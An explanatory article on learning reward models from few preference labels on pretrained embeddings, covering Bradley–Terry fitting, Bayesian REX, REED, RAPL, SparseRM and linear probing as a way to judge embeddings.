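# Evaluating pretrained representations by transfer to new reward functions

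## Reward models, embeddings and preference labels

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their choices between examples. Researchers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, first in robotics and games and now mainly in training chatbots. The standard versions need thousands of choices or more. Others need only a few dozen because they start from a network already trained on other data, so their performance depends heavily on how well that network suits the task. Researchers can measure this in several ways, which can give different results.

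*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that carries a mug of coffee to the breakfast table. The owner may want the mug kept low over the table, so that it survives a slip, or well above it, clear of the other dishes. They may want it far from the laptop in case of spills, or close to the laptop so that the rest of the table stays free. The manufacturer cannot know which the owner prefers, so the robot shows the owner two ways of carrying the mug, the owner picks the better one, and they repeat this about twenty times.

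The owner's wishes, written out in full, would form a *reward function*, a rule that scores how good each behaviour is for this person and this task. Nobody observes that function directly, but the robot's software can learn an approximation of it, called a *reward model*. Each answer from the owner is a *preference label*, which records which of two behaviours someone prefers. The *label budget* is the number of labels allowed for learning one new reward function, in this case twenty.

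Twenty answers are very little next to the size of the input. In the simulated robot arm that Bobu and colleagues used, one movement (a *trajectory*) consists of 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers, of which the simulated person cares about four properties, among them the distance to the laptop and whether the hand stays upright. A pretrained network can turn the long list into a more useful one. The vector of numbers that it computes for an input is the *embedding*, which many papers call a representation. On top of it sits the *head*, the small trainable part that turns an embedding into a reward. The simplest head is one weight per number:

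r(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the embedding of behaviour x, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

For a chatbot, the reward model's input is a prompt and a response. The usual design, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), puts a small linear head on the language model's final internal state. Labels are just as scarce here. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding of 4,096 numbers and has 12 labels for each new user of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) fits a new user's reward from 10 to 20 questions.

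### From choices to rewards

A choice is not a number, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has some positive strength, and that the chance of A winning against B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a reward, the formula becomes

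P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Under this model, mistakes and changes of mind are possible, and they are more likely when two options are nearly equally good.

Training looks for the weights under which the observed choices were most probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which for one label is

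loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

summed over all labels. With a linear head the reward difference equals w · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)), so the whole exercise comes down to what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls logistic regression on reward differences. The fitted weights still give each behaviour a score of its own. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) makes the same point about language models: a linear score for a pair of replies is a score for a single reply, computed twice and subtracted.

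The model is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in that number matters, and the pairs are independent of each other. Real preferences often break these assumptions. For example, no reward function of this kind can represent an owner who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and its convenience surely helps explain why it is so widely used.

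The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the labels determine rewards only up to an additive constant. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory leaves every predicted choice the same. For chatbots, each prompt has its own free constant, since people compare responses only within a prompt. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a reward model scores the better and worse responses to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another at 1 and 0. Both rankings are right and both predicted probabilities are identical, yet the worse response to the first prompt scores 99 points above the better response to the second. Multiplying all rewards by ten also preserves every ranking, but it pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the labels carry some information about scale through how consistently the person chooses.

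### One training step by hand

Suppose the embedding has just two numbers, distance from the laptop and height above the table, in some convenient unit. Trajectory A has the embedding (2, 0.5) and trajectory B has (1, 1). The owner prefers A. The embedding difference, chosen minus rejected, is

d = (2, 0.5) − (1, 1) = (1, −0.5).

A passes further from the laptop and lower over the table. The weights start at (0, 0), so both trajectories have reward zero and the probability of the choice that the owner in fact made is σ(0) = 0.5. One step of gradient descent on the loss changes the weights by

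step size × (1 − p) × d,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. With a step size of 1 that is 0.5 × (1, −0.5), and the weights become (0.5, −0.25). A now has a reward of 0.875 and B one of 0.25. The gap is 0.625, and the probability of the observed choice has risen to σ(0.625), or about 0.65.

The factor (1 − p) makes the steps shrink as the predictions improve. A second step on the same label raises the probability to about 0.74, a smaller gain than the first. The probability never reaches 1, so with only this label the weights would keep growing forever. This is one reason Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large weights when they fit a new user.

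One label also can't establish which features the owner cares about. The weights now give higher reward to paths that are low and far from the laptop, but the owner may have cared only about the laptop, and the chosen path may just have happened to be lower. A comparison in which only the height differs would distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the owner next prefers a trajectory that is one unit higher and otherwise the same, a difference of (0, 1). The model gave that choice a probability of only 0.44, and one more step changes the height weight from −0.25 to about +0.31. With two features, a couple of well-chosen comparisons can correct such an error, but with thousands of features and twenty comparisons, most such errors remain.

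### Frozen embeddings, fine-tuned embeddings and probes

In the worked example, training changed only the two weights. The network that computed the embedding stayed the same, so the embedding is called *frozen*. If training adjusts the network's parameters along with the head, the embedding is called *fine-tuned*.

Freezing the pretrained model saves computation because one can compute its embeddings once, store them and train many heads on them. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on stored embeddings of 10,000 examples in 28 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on the same number of examples took 4,755 seconds on a GPU, even with a method that updates only a small set of added parameters. When labels were few or noisy, the models trained on frozen embeddings did as well as the fine-tuned ones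 or better. On helpfulness data, the fine-tuned Gemma overtook them as labels became more plentiful and accurate. Even the smallest training set had 500 comparisons, 25 times as many as the owner of the coffee mug is willing to provide.

Fine-tuning lets the embedding adapt to the new task, but it can also make the model worse on inputs unlike the training examples. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed in image classifiers that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training examples but leaves those of other inputs largely unchanged. A head fitted to the changed features can therefore fail on the other inputs.

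Many systems fine-tune a network and then freeze it. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3 on about 95,000 preference pairs, then froze it and trained five linear heads on it, each scoring one quality, such as accuracy or clarity. The reward is the average of the five scores. A network described as "frozen" is therefore fixed while the heads train, but may have been fine-tuned before that.

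Wang and colleagues call their heads *probes*, a term with an older meaning. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a measuring tool. It is a small linear model trained to predict some property from a network's activations without changing the network. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum, and a poor score reflects the embedding or the data more than bad luck in training. A linear reward head can have the same form as a linear probe, but it is used to supply rewards rather than to find out what can be read from the embedding.

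*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) surveys work in which linear probes detected syntax, truthfulness and refusals in language models, and adds that pretrained models already encode information about preferences. But in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, a linear probe picked the reply that people preferred only about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

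### Why twenty labels invite false patterns

Labels from people are scarce because each one takes someone's attention to read two responses or watch two trajectories and choose between them. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from an AI model at less than a cent. The cheap labels help with general notions of a good answer. They are less useful for learning one owner's feelings about mugs and laptops, which the AI model can't know until the owner has revealed them somehow. People also differ in ways that no average would satisfy. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that finds lost items for two users. A dog owner wants it to bark and roam as if following a scent, while a user of smart devices wants a methodical scan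 and a chime.

With so few labels, how much must be learned from them matters a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that finding a user's weights is plain logistic regression if the embedding is fixed. When the features must also be learned from the labels, the reward contains a product of two unknowns, and the problem has many local optima. The solution is also not unique, since doubling a feature and halving its weight gives the same reward.

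The more serious problem is that many different features fit the same few choices. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot which learns both at once easily picks up *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold only in the training examples. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In the training trajectories the spoon nearly always came from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth shrank together with the true distance. The reward model relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so it gave its highest rewards to a spoon moving behind the person's head. It made this error despite training on 52,326 comparisons and ranking 97.6% of unseen ones correctly. Having few comparisons makes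 such errors more likely, but having many does not rule them out if they all leave out the same cases.

A good embedding rules out some errors. If the feeding robot's embedding had contained the true distance instead of the signed one, a linear head could not have made this mistake. But freezing the embedding is not enough, because a linear head on 4,096 numbers can usually fit 12 labels perfectly in infinitely many ways. Xu and colleagues therefore give each user only a handful of weights over a set of basic rewards that all users share. This works only if the embedding has kept the information people care about.

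### Three ways to judge an embedding

Researchers evaluate a pretrained embedding in three ways, and many use more than one. They can train a linear probe to predict features they know matter, such as the distance to a laptop, and report its mean squared error as the feature prediction error. They can train new reward models on the embedding for held-out reward functions, which come from people or tasks not used in pretraining, and report the test preference accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons these models rank correctly. They can also have a robot plan, or a chatbot answer, using the learned reward and judge the resulting behaviour.

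## Learning a reward model from few labels on a pretrained embedding

However researchers judge an embedding, they build reward models on it in much the same way. Part of the work is expensive and happens once. The rest is cheap, and they repeat it for each new person or task:

1. Pretrain a network on data that require nothing from the new person, such as recorded robot movements, ordinary text or comparisons from earlier tasks.
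2. Freeze the network, so that each behaviour keeps the same embedding from then on.
3. Run every trajectory or response through the network once and store the embeddings.
4. Show the person pairs of behaviours and record which one they prefer.
5. Fit a small head to the stored embeddings of those pairs, usually with the cross-entropy loss.
6. Check the fitted reward on comparisons that played no part in the fitting.

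Small label budgets cause problems in steps 4 and 6. Many systems train several reward models and show the person the pairs on which the models disagree most, since those labels should be the most informative. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found that such pairs often look identical to a human, so they let people skip a pair and picked more pairs at random.

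Someone who has given twenty labels can spare few for testing the reward model. With five held-out labels, the measured accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%. Many experiments therefore replace the person with a known reward function, which can label thousands of pairs automatically. Held-out pairs can also be too easy. If all comparisons come from one ranking of a few trajectories, a reward model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C, so a correct prediction on that last pair is not evidence that the model generalizes.

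### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced Bayesian REX, an early and nearly complete example of this approach, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They tested it on five Atari games. For each game, the method had 12 recordings of mediocre play with the score masked, and 66 labels, one for each pair of recordings, marking the one with the higher true score.

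The network takes four consecutive greyscale frames, 28,224 pixel values in all, and compresses them to an embedding of 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues pretrained it on four self-supervised tasks, for which the recordings themselves supply the right answers:

- Inverse dynamics: predict the action from the embeddings of the moments before and after it. The network can do this by tracking only what the player controls.
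- Forward dynamics: predict what comes next from an embedding and an action. This takes information about short-term changes elsewhere on the screen.
- Temporal distance: predict how many steps separate two moments of the same recording, which depends on long-term progress through the game.
- Autoencoding: rebuild the frames from the 64 numbers, which favours an embedding that keeps a little of everything.

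A fifth loss trained the embedding to predict the preference labels. All the predictors except the autoencoder were single layers, which encourages the network to store information in a form that a linear head can use.

After pretraining they froze the network and made the reward of each moment s linear in its embedding, R(s) = w · φ(s). The reward of a whole recording τ is the sum over its moments. The weights are the same at every moment, so they come out of the sum:

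R(τ) = Σ w · φ(s) = w · Σ φ(s) = w · Φ(τ).

Φ(τ), the sum of the recording's embeddings, does not depend on w, so one can compute it once and then use 64 numbers per recording instead of the frames. This would not work with a nonlinear head on each moment or with a network that is still training. If the network were still training, every candidate reward would need a new pass over every frame of every recording.

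The saving matters because Brown and colleagues wanted the whole range of reward functions that fit the labels, where most methods return only the best one. That range is the posterior distribution,

P(w | labels) ∝ P(w) × Π σ(w · Φ(preferred) − w · Φ(other)),

where the product runs over the 66 labels and P(w) expresses what one assumes about the weights beforehand. They drew samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The procedure starts from random weights, scaled to length 1. It adds a little random noise and rescales. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, it moves to them. If they have a lower one, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two and otherwise stays put. After an initial stretch, the weights along the way are samples from the posterior.

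Each step takes 12 dot products of 64-dimensional vectors, or 768 multiplications. A laptop without a GPU produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The older approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, has to train an agent to play well under every candidate reward, so one sample took more than ten hours on a GPU. But neighbouring samples in a chain are very similar, so 100,000 of them carry far less information than 100,000 independent draws would.

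Brown and colleagues then trained game-playing agents on two rewards from the posterior, the average of the samples and the most probable one, and recorded the agents' true scores. They compared these with T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward network to the same labels. They also repeated the experiment with an embedding pretrained on the self-supervised tasks alone. The last column below gives the score of the better of the two agents trained with that embedding.

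| Game | Best recording | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX | Self-supervised tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 180 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 367 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 683 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 396 |

Bayesian REX beat the best recording in all five games and T-REX in three. The last column matters most for anyone who hopes to reuse an embedding. Without the fifth loss, the labels had no effect on the embedding, and the agents played worse than the best recording in three games. In the full method, the same 66 labels were used to train both the embedding and the head. Bayesian REX is therefore good evidence that the procedure is fast, but weaker evidence that an embedding can work for a reward function it wasn't trained on.

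The stored sums also give a quick test for bad rewards. Once the summed embeddings are averaged over an agent's games, a single matrix multiplication gives the agent's predicted reward under every sampled w. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing and so survives until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps. It scored no points, yet its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a partly trained agent that scored 2,587. But the idle agent's predicted reward varied enormously across the samples, with a 5th percentile of −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained agent. In Seaquest, the idle agent's predicted reward was high even at the 5th percentile, and the error disappeared only when they added a ranked recording of an idle agent.

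Some of this uncertainty arises because the labels constrain the weights only through differences between 12 stored vectors, which span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions. The labels carry no information about the weights in the other 53, so the samples vary almost freely there. Behaviour unlike the recordings can have large components in those dimensions, and summing over nearly 100,000 steps magnifies them. Drawing more samples does not help with this, or when the embedding lacks something the reward depends on. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds assume good pretraining, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

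### What to pretrain on

REED, a method from *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, relies mainly on predicting dynamics, which is one of five losses in Bayesian REX. One network encodes a state and an action together, and a simple second network predicts the embedding of the next state from that code. Actions with similar outcomes should then get similar codes, so a label about one of them also informs the reward of the others. The reward is a linear layer on the code. Every step the robot takes supplies another training example without needing a label, and the encoder keeps training on these examples, so the embedding is not frozen.

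Metcalf and colleagues trained robots using labels from simulated teachers and measured their return as a percentage of that achieved by a robot trained on the true reward. For a walking figure, REED reached 66% with 50 labels, while PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on, reached 21% with 50 labels and 74% with 500. The same three figures were 70%, 35% and 86% for a running cheetah, and 65%, 38% and 56% for a four-legged walker. The paper describes REED with 50 labels as equalling PEBBLE with 500, which holds for the four-legged walker but is somewhat generous for the other two robots. The REED figures come from the better of two variants in each case, and the spread between runs was around 20 percentage points.

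A control experiment supports the idea that learning dynamics made the difference. When Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one based on altered images, performance with 50 labels barely improved. But the gains from predicting dynamics were smaller on tasks where an arm handles objects. Even with 2,500 labels, a button-pressing robot reached only 49%, compared with 37% for PEBBLE. One REED variant collapsed on these tasks because consecutive observations were so similar. Its encoder gave every state the same code, which made the next code trivial to predict but left no way to tell good behaviour from bad.

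The activations of an agent trained for some other purpose are another candidate embedding that needs no labels. An agent that works among people may need to model what they want, and its activations would then already contain that information. The evidence for this is thin. In a gridworld where a simulated human punishes an agent for taking too many apples, a predictor fine-tuned from part of the agent's network did better with 50 labelled examples than one trained on raw observations. In the shooting game Doom, predictors built on the agent's network had no such advantage.

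Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on preferences themselves, drawn from ten earlier tasks of a simulated robot arm. They used a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters ψ that minimise

Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i),

where D_i holds the labels of earlier task i, L is the preference loss and α a step size. The expression ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i) is the network after one training step on task i. The search therefore rewards a starting point that is good after a little training, whatever its quality before.

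On six new tasks, the method used a twentieth of PEBBLE's labels and succeeded nearly every time in most of them. Closing a window or a door took 200 artificial labels, opening a drawer took 1,000, and a sweeping task took 2,500. People could provide roughly as many labels as the easier tasks required. With 64 human answers, the robot learned to close the window, while PEBBLE failed completely. In a smaller test with four users, performance dropped only when a user's answers agreed with the intended reward less than about 75% of the time.

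These savings depend on 1.5 million artificial labels from earlier tasks (ten tasks, with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation). The whole reward network also adapts to the new task, so the results show more about its value as a starting point for training than as a frozen embedding. Earlier tasks can also bias the reward towards an unhelpful strategy. PEBBLE made progress at closing a door by slamming the arm into it, while the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which is harder and unnecessary for this task. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

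A robot could instead learn its visual features from the one person it serves. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, RAPL, that uses all of the user's labels to train the embedding and none to train a head. The user ranks three videos at a time, and training adjusts the last layer of an image network until videos that the user ranks close together are also close together in the embedding. The reward then needs no fitting, because it measures how well the robot's frames match those of a video the user likes. It does this with optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points in the way that minimizes the total distance between them.

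In simulation, a robot arm had to push objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated user, it succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as an arm trained on the true reward. Success fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Ordinary reward learning from 150 rankings succeeded around 10% of the time or less. The same matching procedure did no better when it used standard image networks without the user's rankings, which suggests that most of the improvement came from adapting the features.

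Tian and colleagues also tested real robots, with only 20 human rankings per task. Collecting 200 would have taken about a day in their setup. The share of trials in which the robot behaved as the user wished rose from 20% to 80% for picking up a cup by its handle, from 40% to 70% for lifting a bag of chips without crushing it, and from 20% to 50% for placing a fork. Each figure comes from 15 trials, so ten points is only one or two trials, but each improvement was at least 30 points.

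RAPL's training objective does not favor preserving features that the current user ignores, though the next user may care about them. Its success rates do not measure this drawback. An embedding pretrained on dynamics or on many tasks is initially less suited to any one user but more likely to serve several.

### Small heads on language models

Storing a chatbot's embeddings takes almost no extra computation, because the language model already computes them as it writes. Sun and colleagues represented each response with 2,048 numbers and trained a three-layer head with fewer than 600,000 parameters. They used an existing reward model instead of human annotators, so they could set the share of wrong labels anywhere from 5% to 45%. On harmlessness data, the small heads matched fine-tuned language models throughout, which they did not do on helpfulness data. Frozen embeddings from the same network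 can thus be sufficient for one kind of preference but not another.

Stored embeddings also make thorough testing practical. Sun and colleagues kept 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and a small head can score them all in about a minute. An ordinary reward model would need six million forward passes and more than 100 GPU hours to run this test for three language models on two datasets. With stored embeddings, Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in under a day on one CPU server. When labels are few, results depend heavily on which pairs were labeled, and the obvious way to reduce this variation is to average over many runs.

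*SparseRM* reduces the input further before it trains a head. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. The method has three stages:

1. Count how often each direction is active for preferred responses and for rejected ones. Keep the 128 that lean most towards the preferred responses and the 128 that lean most towards the rejected ones.
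2. Take the dot product of the model's activation with each of these 256 directions.
3. Train a small head on the 256 results, with a loss that asks the preferred response to win by a set margin.

SparseRM's head has 130,000 trainable parameters, while the competing methods, which adapted the language model Gemma 2 9B itself, had between 39 and 108 million. All of them trained on about 1,000 labelled samples per dataset. SparseRM was the most accurate on questions about truthfulness. On two safety datasets, it beat most of the others and came close to the strongest, GRAM.

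In both comparisons, the large competitors used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, so neither experiment shows how well a fully fine-tuned large model would have done. SparseRM also uses its labels twice, first to choose the directions and then to fit the head. That is reasonable with 1,000 samples. With 20 pairs, however, the measured difference in frequency for a direction that is active half the time would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so among many thousands of directions, many would look relevant by chance.

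### How the error shrinks with more labels

For the simplest case, a linear head on known features, there is a mathematical guarantee. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved it in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Let k be the number of features, n the number of labels, w* the true weights and ŵ the weights that logistic regression finds. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the bound is

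‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) · √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. The left-hand side has a concrete meaning. If d_i is the embedding difference for labelled pair i, then

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ = √( (1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w*) · d_i)² ).

The typical error in the predicted reward gap between the two options of a labelled pair shrinks roughly as √(k/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

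The rate depends on the noise in the choices and the curvature of the loss. At the true weights, the random part of each choice pulls the fit slightly in one direction or another. Averaging over n labels reduces these pulls to a combined size of about √(k/n) across k dimensions. How far this moves the weights depends on how sharply the loss curves. The smallest curvature the logistic function can have when no reward gap exceeds G is γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^−G). Large gaps make choices almost certain, and a nearly certain choice gives little information about the exact size of the gap. The factor 1/γ therefore rises from about 5 for G = 1 to about 22 for G = 3.

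For the coffee robot, with four features and twenty labels, √(k/n) is 0.45. For the Chatbot Arena users, with 4,096 dimensions and 12 labels, it is about 18. Multiplying by 1/γ makes even the coffee robot's guarantee too loose to be useful. The bound shows how dimension and labels trade off, but it can't be used to predict a particular reward model's error, which can be much lower than the bound with a good prior or strong regularisation.

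The result also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that each label is independent of the others, and that embeddings and weights have bounded length. Bayesian REX violates the independence assumption, since its 66 labels all follow from one ranking of 12 recordings. The guarantee also covers only reward gaps like those in the labelled pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that an agent that maximises the fitted reward can do badly where the comparisons gave little information. They get better guarantees by rating each option at the low end of its plausible rewards, much as Brown and colleagues did with the 5th percentile.

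The strongest assumption is that the true reward is linear in the embedding, so that some w* gives exactly r(x) = w* · φ(x). Suppose the coffee owner likes the mug at a middle height, h₀, and dislikes it both lower and higher. If the embedding contains only the height h, a linear head can learn "higher is better" or "lower is better", and both are wrong. Even a million labels would not fix this. If the embedding also contains h², a linear head can represent the preference, because −(h − h₀)² = −h² + 2h₀h − h₀², which is linear in h and h² apart from a constant that cancels in every comparison. But the head then has one more weight to estimate from the same twenty labels. In general, a larger embedding makes it more likely that some linear head can represent the owner's preferences, but finding that head takes more labels.

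## The case for probing an embedding for known features

If researchers know which features a person's preferences depend on, they can probe a frozen embedding for those features. This lets them check, before the person has given any labels, whether a linear head on the embedding could represent those preferences. For the coffee robot, Bobu and colleagues gave their simulated person four features: the hand's distance from the table, its tilt away from upright, its horizontal distance from the laptop, and its distance from a human, which counts as shorter in front of the human than at their side.

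The main attraction of a probe is that it gives a separate error for each feature. An engineer can't tell what to fix from knowing only that a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. But if a probe predicts the first three features well and the distance from the human no better than a constant guess would, the engineer knows what the embedding lacks and can add pretraining data in which the arm passes people at different distances. Probing also takes little compute and gives nearly the same result every time, whereas two agents trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward can end up with very different scores.

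### Feature prediction error

Bobu and colleagues scored their embeddings by *feature prediction error* (FPE). Let f(x) be the list of true features of behaviour x, and φ(x) its frozen embedding. Linear regression on a training set finds the matrix A and the offset b that best predict f(x) from φ(x). On m behaviours that played no part in the regression,

FPE = (1/m) Σ ‖f(x_j) − (Aφ(x_j) + b)‖².

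The expression between the double bars is the probe's error on one behaviour, which is squared and summed over the features, so lower is better. Features in different units, such as degrees and metres, need rescaling first, or the feature with the largest values will dominate the total. If each feature has a variance of 1, a probe that has learned nothing scores about 1 per feature.

A low FPE says something about every reward function built from these features. In the simulations, each true reward is a weighted sum of the four, r(x) = w · f(x). Write e(x) for the probe's error, so that f(x) = Aφ(x) + b + e(x). Then

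r(x) = (Aᵀw) · φ(x) + w · b + w · e(x).

The first term is a linear head on the embedding, with weights Aᵀw. The second is a constant, which cancels in every comparison. Only the third is an error, and its square is at most ‖w‖² ‖e(x)‖². Averaged over the unseen behaviours, this gives

mean squared reward error ≤ ‖w‖² × FPE.

With weights of length 1 and an FPE of 0.04, some linear head predicts the reward to within about 0.2 on a typical behaviour. The same bound holds for any owner whose wishes are a weighted sum of the four features, whether they want the mug near the laptop or far from it. Testing ten particular reward functions can't establish a bound that general. But the bound applies to the best possible linear head, and twenty labels may not be enough to find it.

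### Why the probe is linear

A more flexible probe, such as a neural network with several layers, would often predict the features better, but it would make the test less informative. GridRobot, the simpler of the two simulations in Bobu and colleagues' experiments, is an example. Each trajectory consists of 19 numbers, including the hand's final angle, which ranges from −90° to 90° in steps of 30°. The simulated person cares about the angle's absolute value, which is how far the hand tilts in either direction.

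A flexible probe on the 19 raw numbers could learn to drop the minus sign and predict the tilt perfectly. It could do the same with any embedding that loses no information, however that information is arranged. A linear probe on the angle can't drop the sign. If all seven angles are equally common, its best prediction is the average tilt of 51° every time, with a typical error of 31°, because the positive and negative angles cancel out. A linear reward head would fail in the same way, as it does for the owner who likes the mug at a middle height.

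The main reason to use a linear probe is that the reward head will be linear too. Such heads are useful in practice. *Q-Probe* (2024) adapts a language model to a task by learning a linear function on its embedding and using it to reweight candidate answers. A flexible probe might also learn the feature instead of finding it in the embedding. Researchers address this problem with control tasks and measures of description length. The argument for a linear probe is weaker when the head has several layers, like those of Sun and colleagues, because such a head could also drop the minus sign.

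### Probe scores and game scores on Atari

The bound on reward error doesn't show that embeddings with good probe scores lead to good behaviour. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on nine Atari games. They pretrained image networks on 1.5 million frames from a weak, partly trained player, without using the rewards. Then they froze each network and trained two linear probes on its embedding:

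- The reward probe predicts whether a reward occurs in a given state.
- The action probe predicts which action a fully trained player took there.

Each probe used 100,000 frames, 80,000 of them for training. The score was F1, which for the reward probe combines the share of predicted rewards that are real with the share of real rewards that the probe detects. Plain accuracy would have been nearly useless because only 1.5% of the Seaquest frames contain a reward. A probe that always predicted "no reward" would be right 98.5% of the time.

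Zhang and colleagues also trained game-playing agents on the frozen embeddings for 100,000 steps, or roughly two hours of human play, with ten runs per game. One run takes 8 to 12 hours on a GPU, while one reward probe takes ten minutes. Ten runs of ten hours take 600 times as long as one probe, which matches the largest saving they report.

To compare probe scores with game scores they used Spearman's rank correlation,

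ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pretraining methods and d is the difference between a method's rank on the probe and its rank in the games. A value of 1 means that both orders are the same. The published results list nine methods. Four have the same rank in both orders, four are off by one place and one is off by two, so Σ d² = 8 and the reward probe's correlation is 1 − 48/720, or 0.93.

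The action probe did much worse. Zhang and colleagues give its correlation as 0.39 across seven of the methods, while the reward probe reaches 0.86 on the same seven. These figures use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of runs. If the median game is used instead, the action probe's correlation rises to 0.57. With only seven methods, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so there is little evidence that the action probe predicts anything.

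The correlation was measured across only nine methods, and they are similar. All of them train a network to predict its own future embeddings, using one of two loss functions, and seven use the same image network. The correlation might be lower for embeddings pretrained in quite different ways. It also depends on averaging over games. In single games, it was significant at the 1% level only for Boxing, Seaquest and Assault. However, the reward probe's correlation was exactly the same when Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on frames from an expert player instead of a near-random one.

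Probes that need little compute are most useful for trying out many designs. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inverse dynamics task from one pretraining method, the reward probe's F1 score fell from 57 to 26 and the action probe's from 23 to 6. The probes revealed that the embedding had partly collapsed, without any reinforcement learning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) later adopted both probes for their work on Atari in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*.

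One result is less favorable to probing for features in the strict sense, such as the position of a ball, as opposed to rewards or expert actions. On four of the games, Zhang and colleagues also ran AtariARI, an older set of probes whose labels come from the emulator's memory and record the state of the game. The average AtariARI score correlated with the game scores at only 0.53, compared with 0.78 for the reward probe. With so few methods and games, the gap could be chance. A plausible explanation, though, is that the AtariARI average counts every category of facts equally, whether or not it matters for playing well. FPE counts only the features that the reward depends on, so someone has to know what those features are.

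### Probing reward models for six qualities

For chatbots, no emulator supplies the true features, so researchers use ratings. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing collections of rated responses into a benchmark called MRMBench, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, a linear classifier is trained on a reward model's frozen final-layer state to predict a response's rating, with two grades in the easy version and three in the hard one. The training sets range from 9,829 responses for coherence to 14,735 for verbosity. The test set has 1,000 responses for harmlessness and 1,038 for each of the other qualities. The idea is the same as in FPE, except that the measure is accuracy instead of squared error.

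Training one of these probes on two GPUs takes 12 minutes for a two-billion-parameter model and over two and a half hours for a 27-billion-parameter one. The results vary somewhat between runs. Huo and colleagues repeated the test on eight leading reward models with three random seeds, and the rankings correlated at about 0.89, so models with similar scores can swap ranks.

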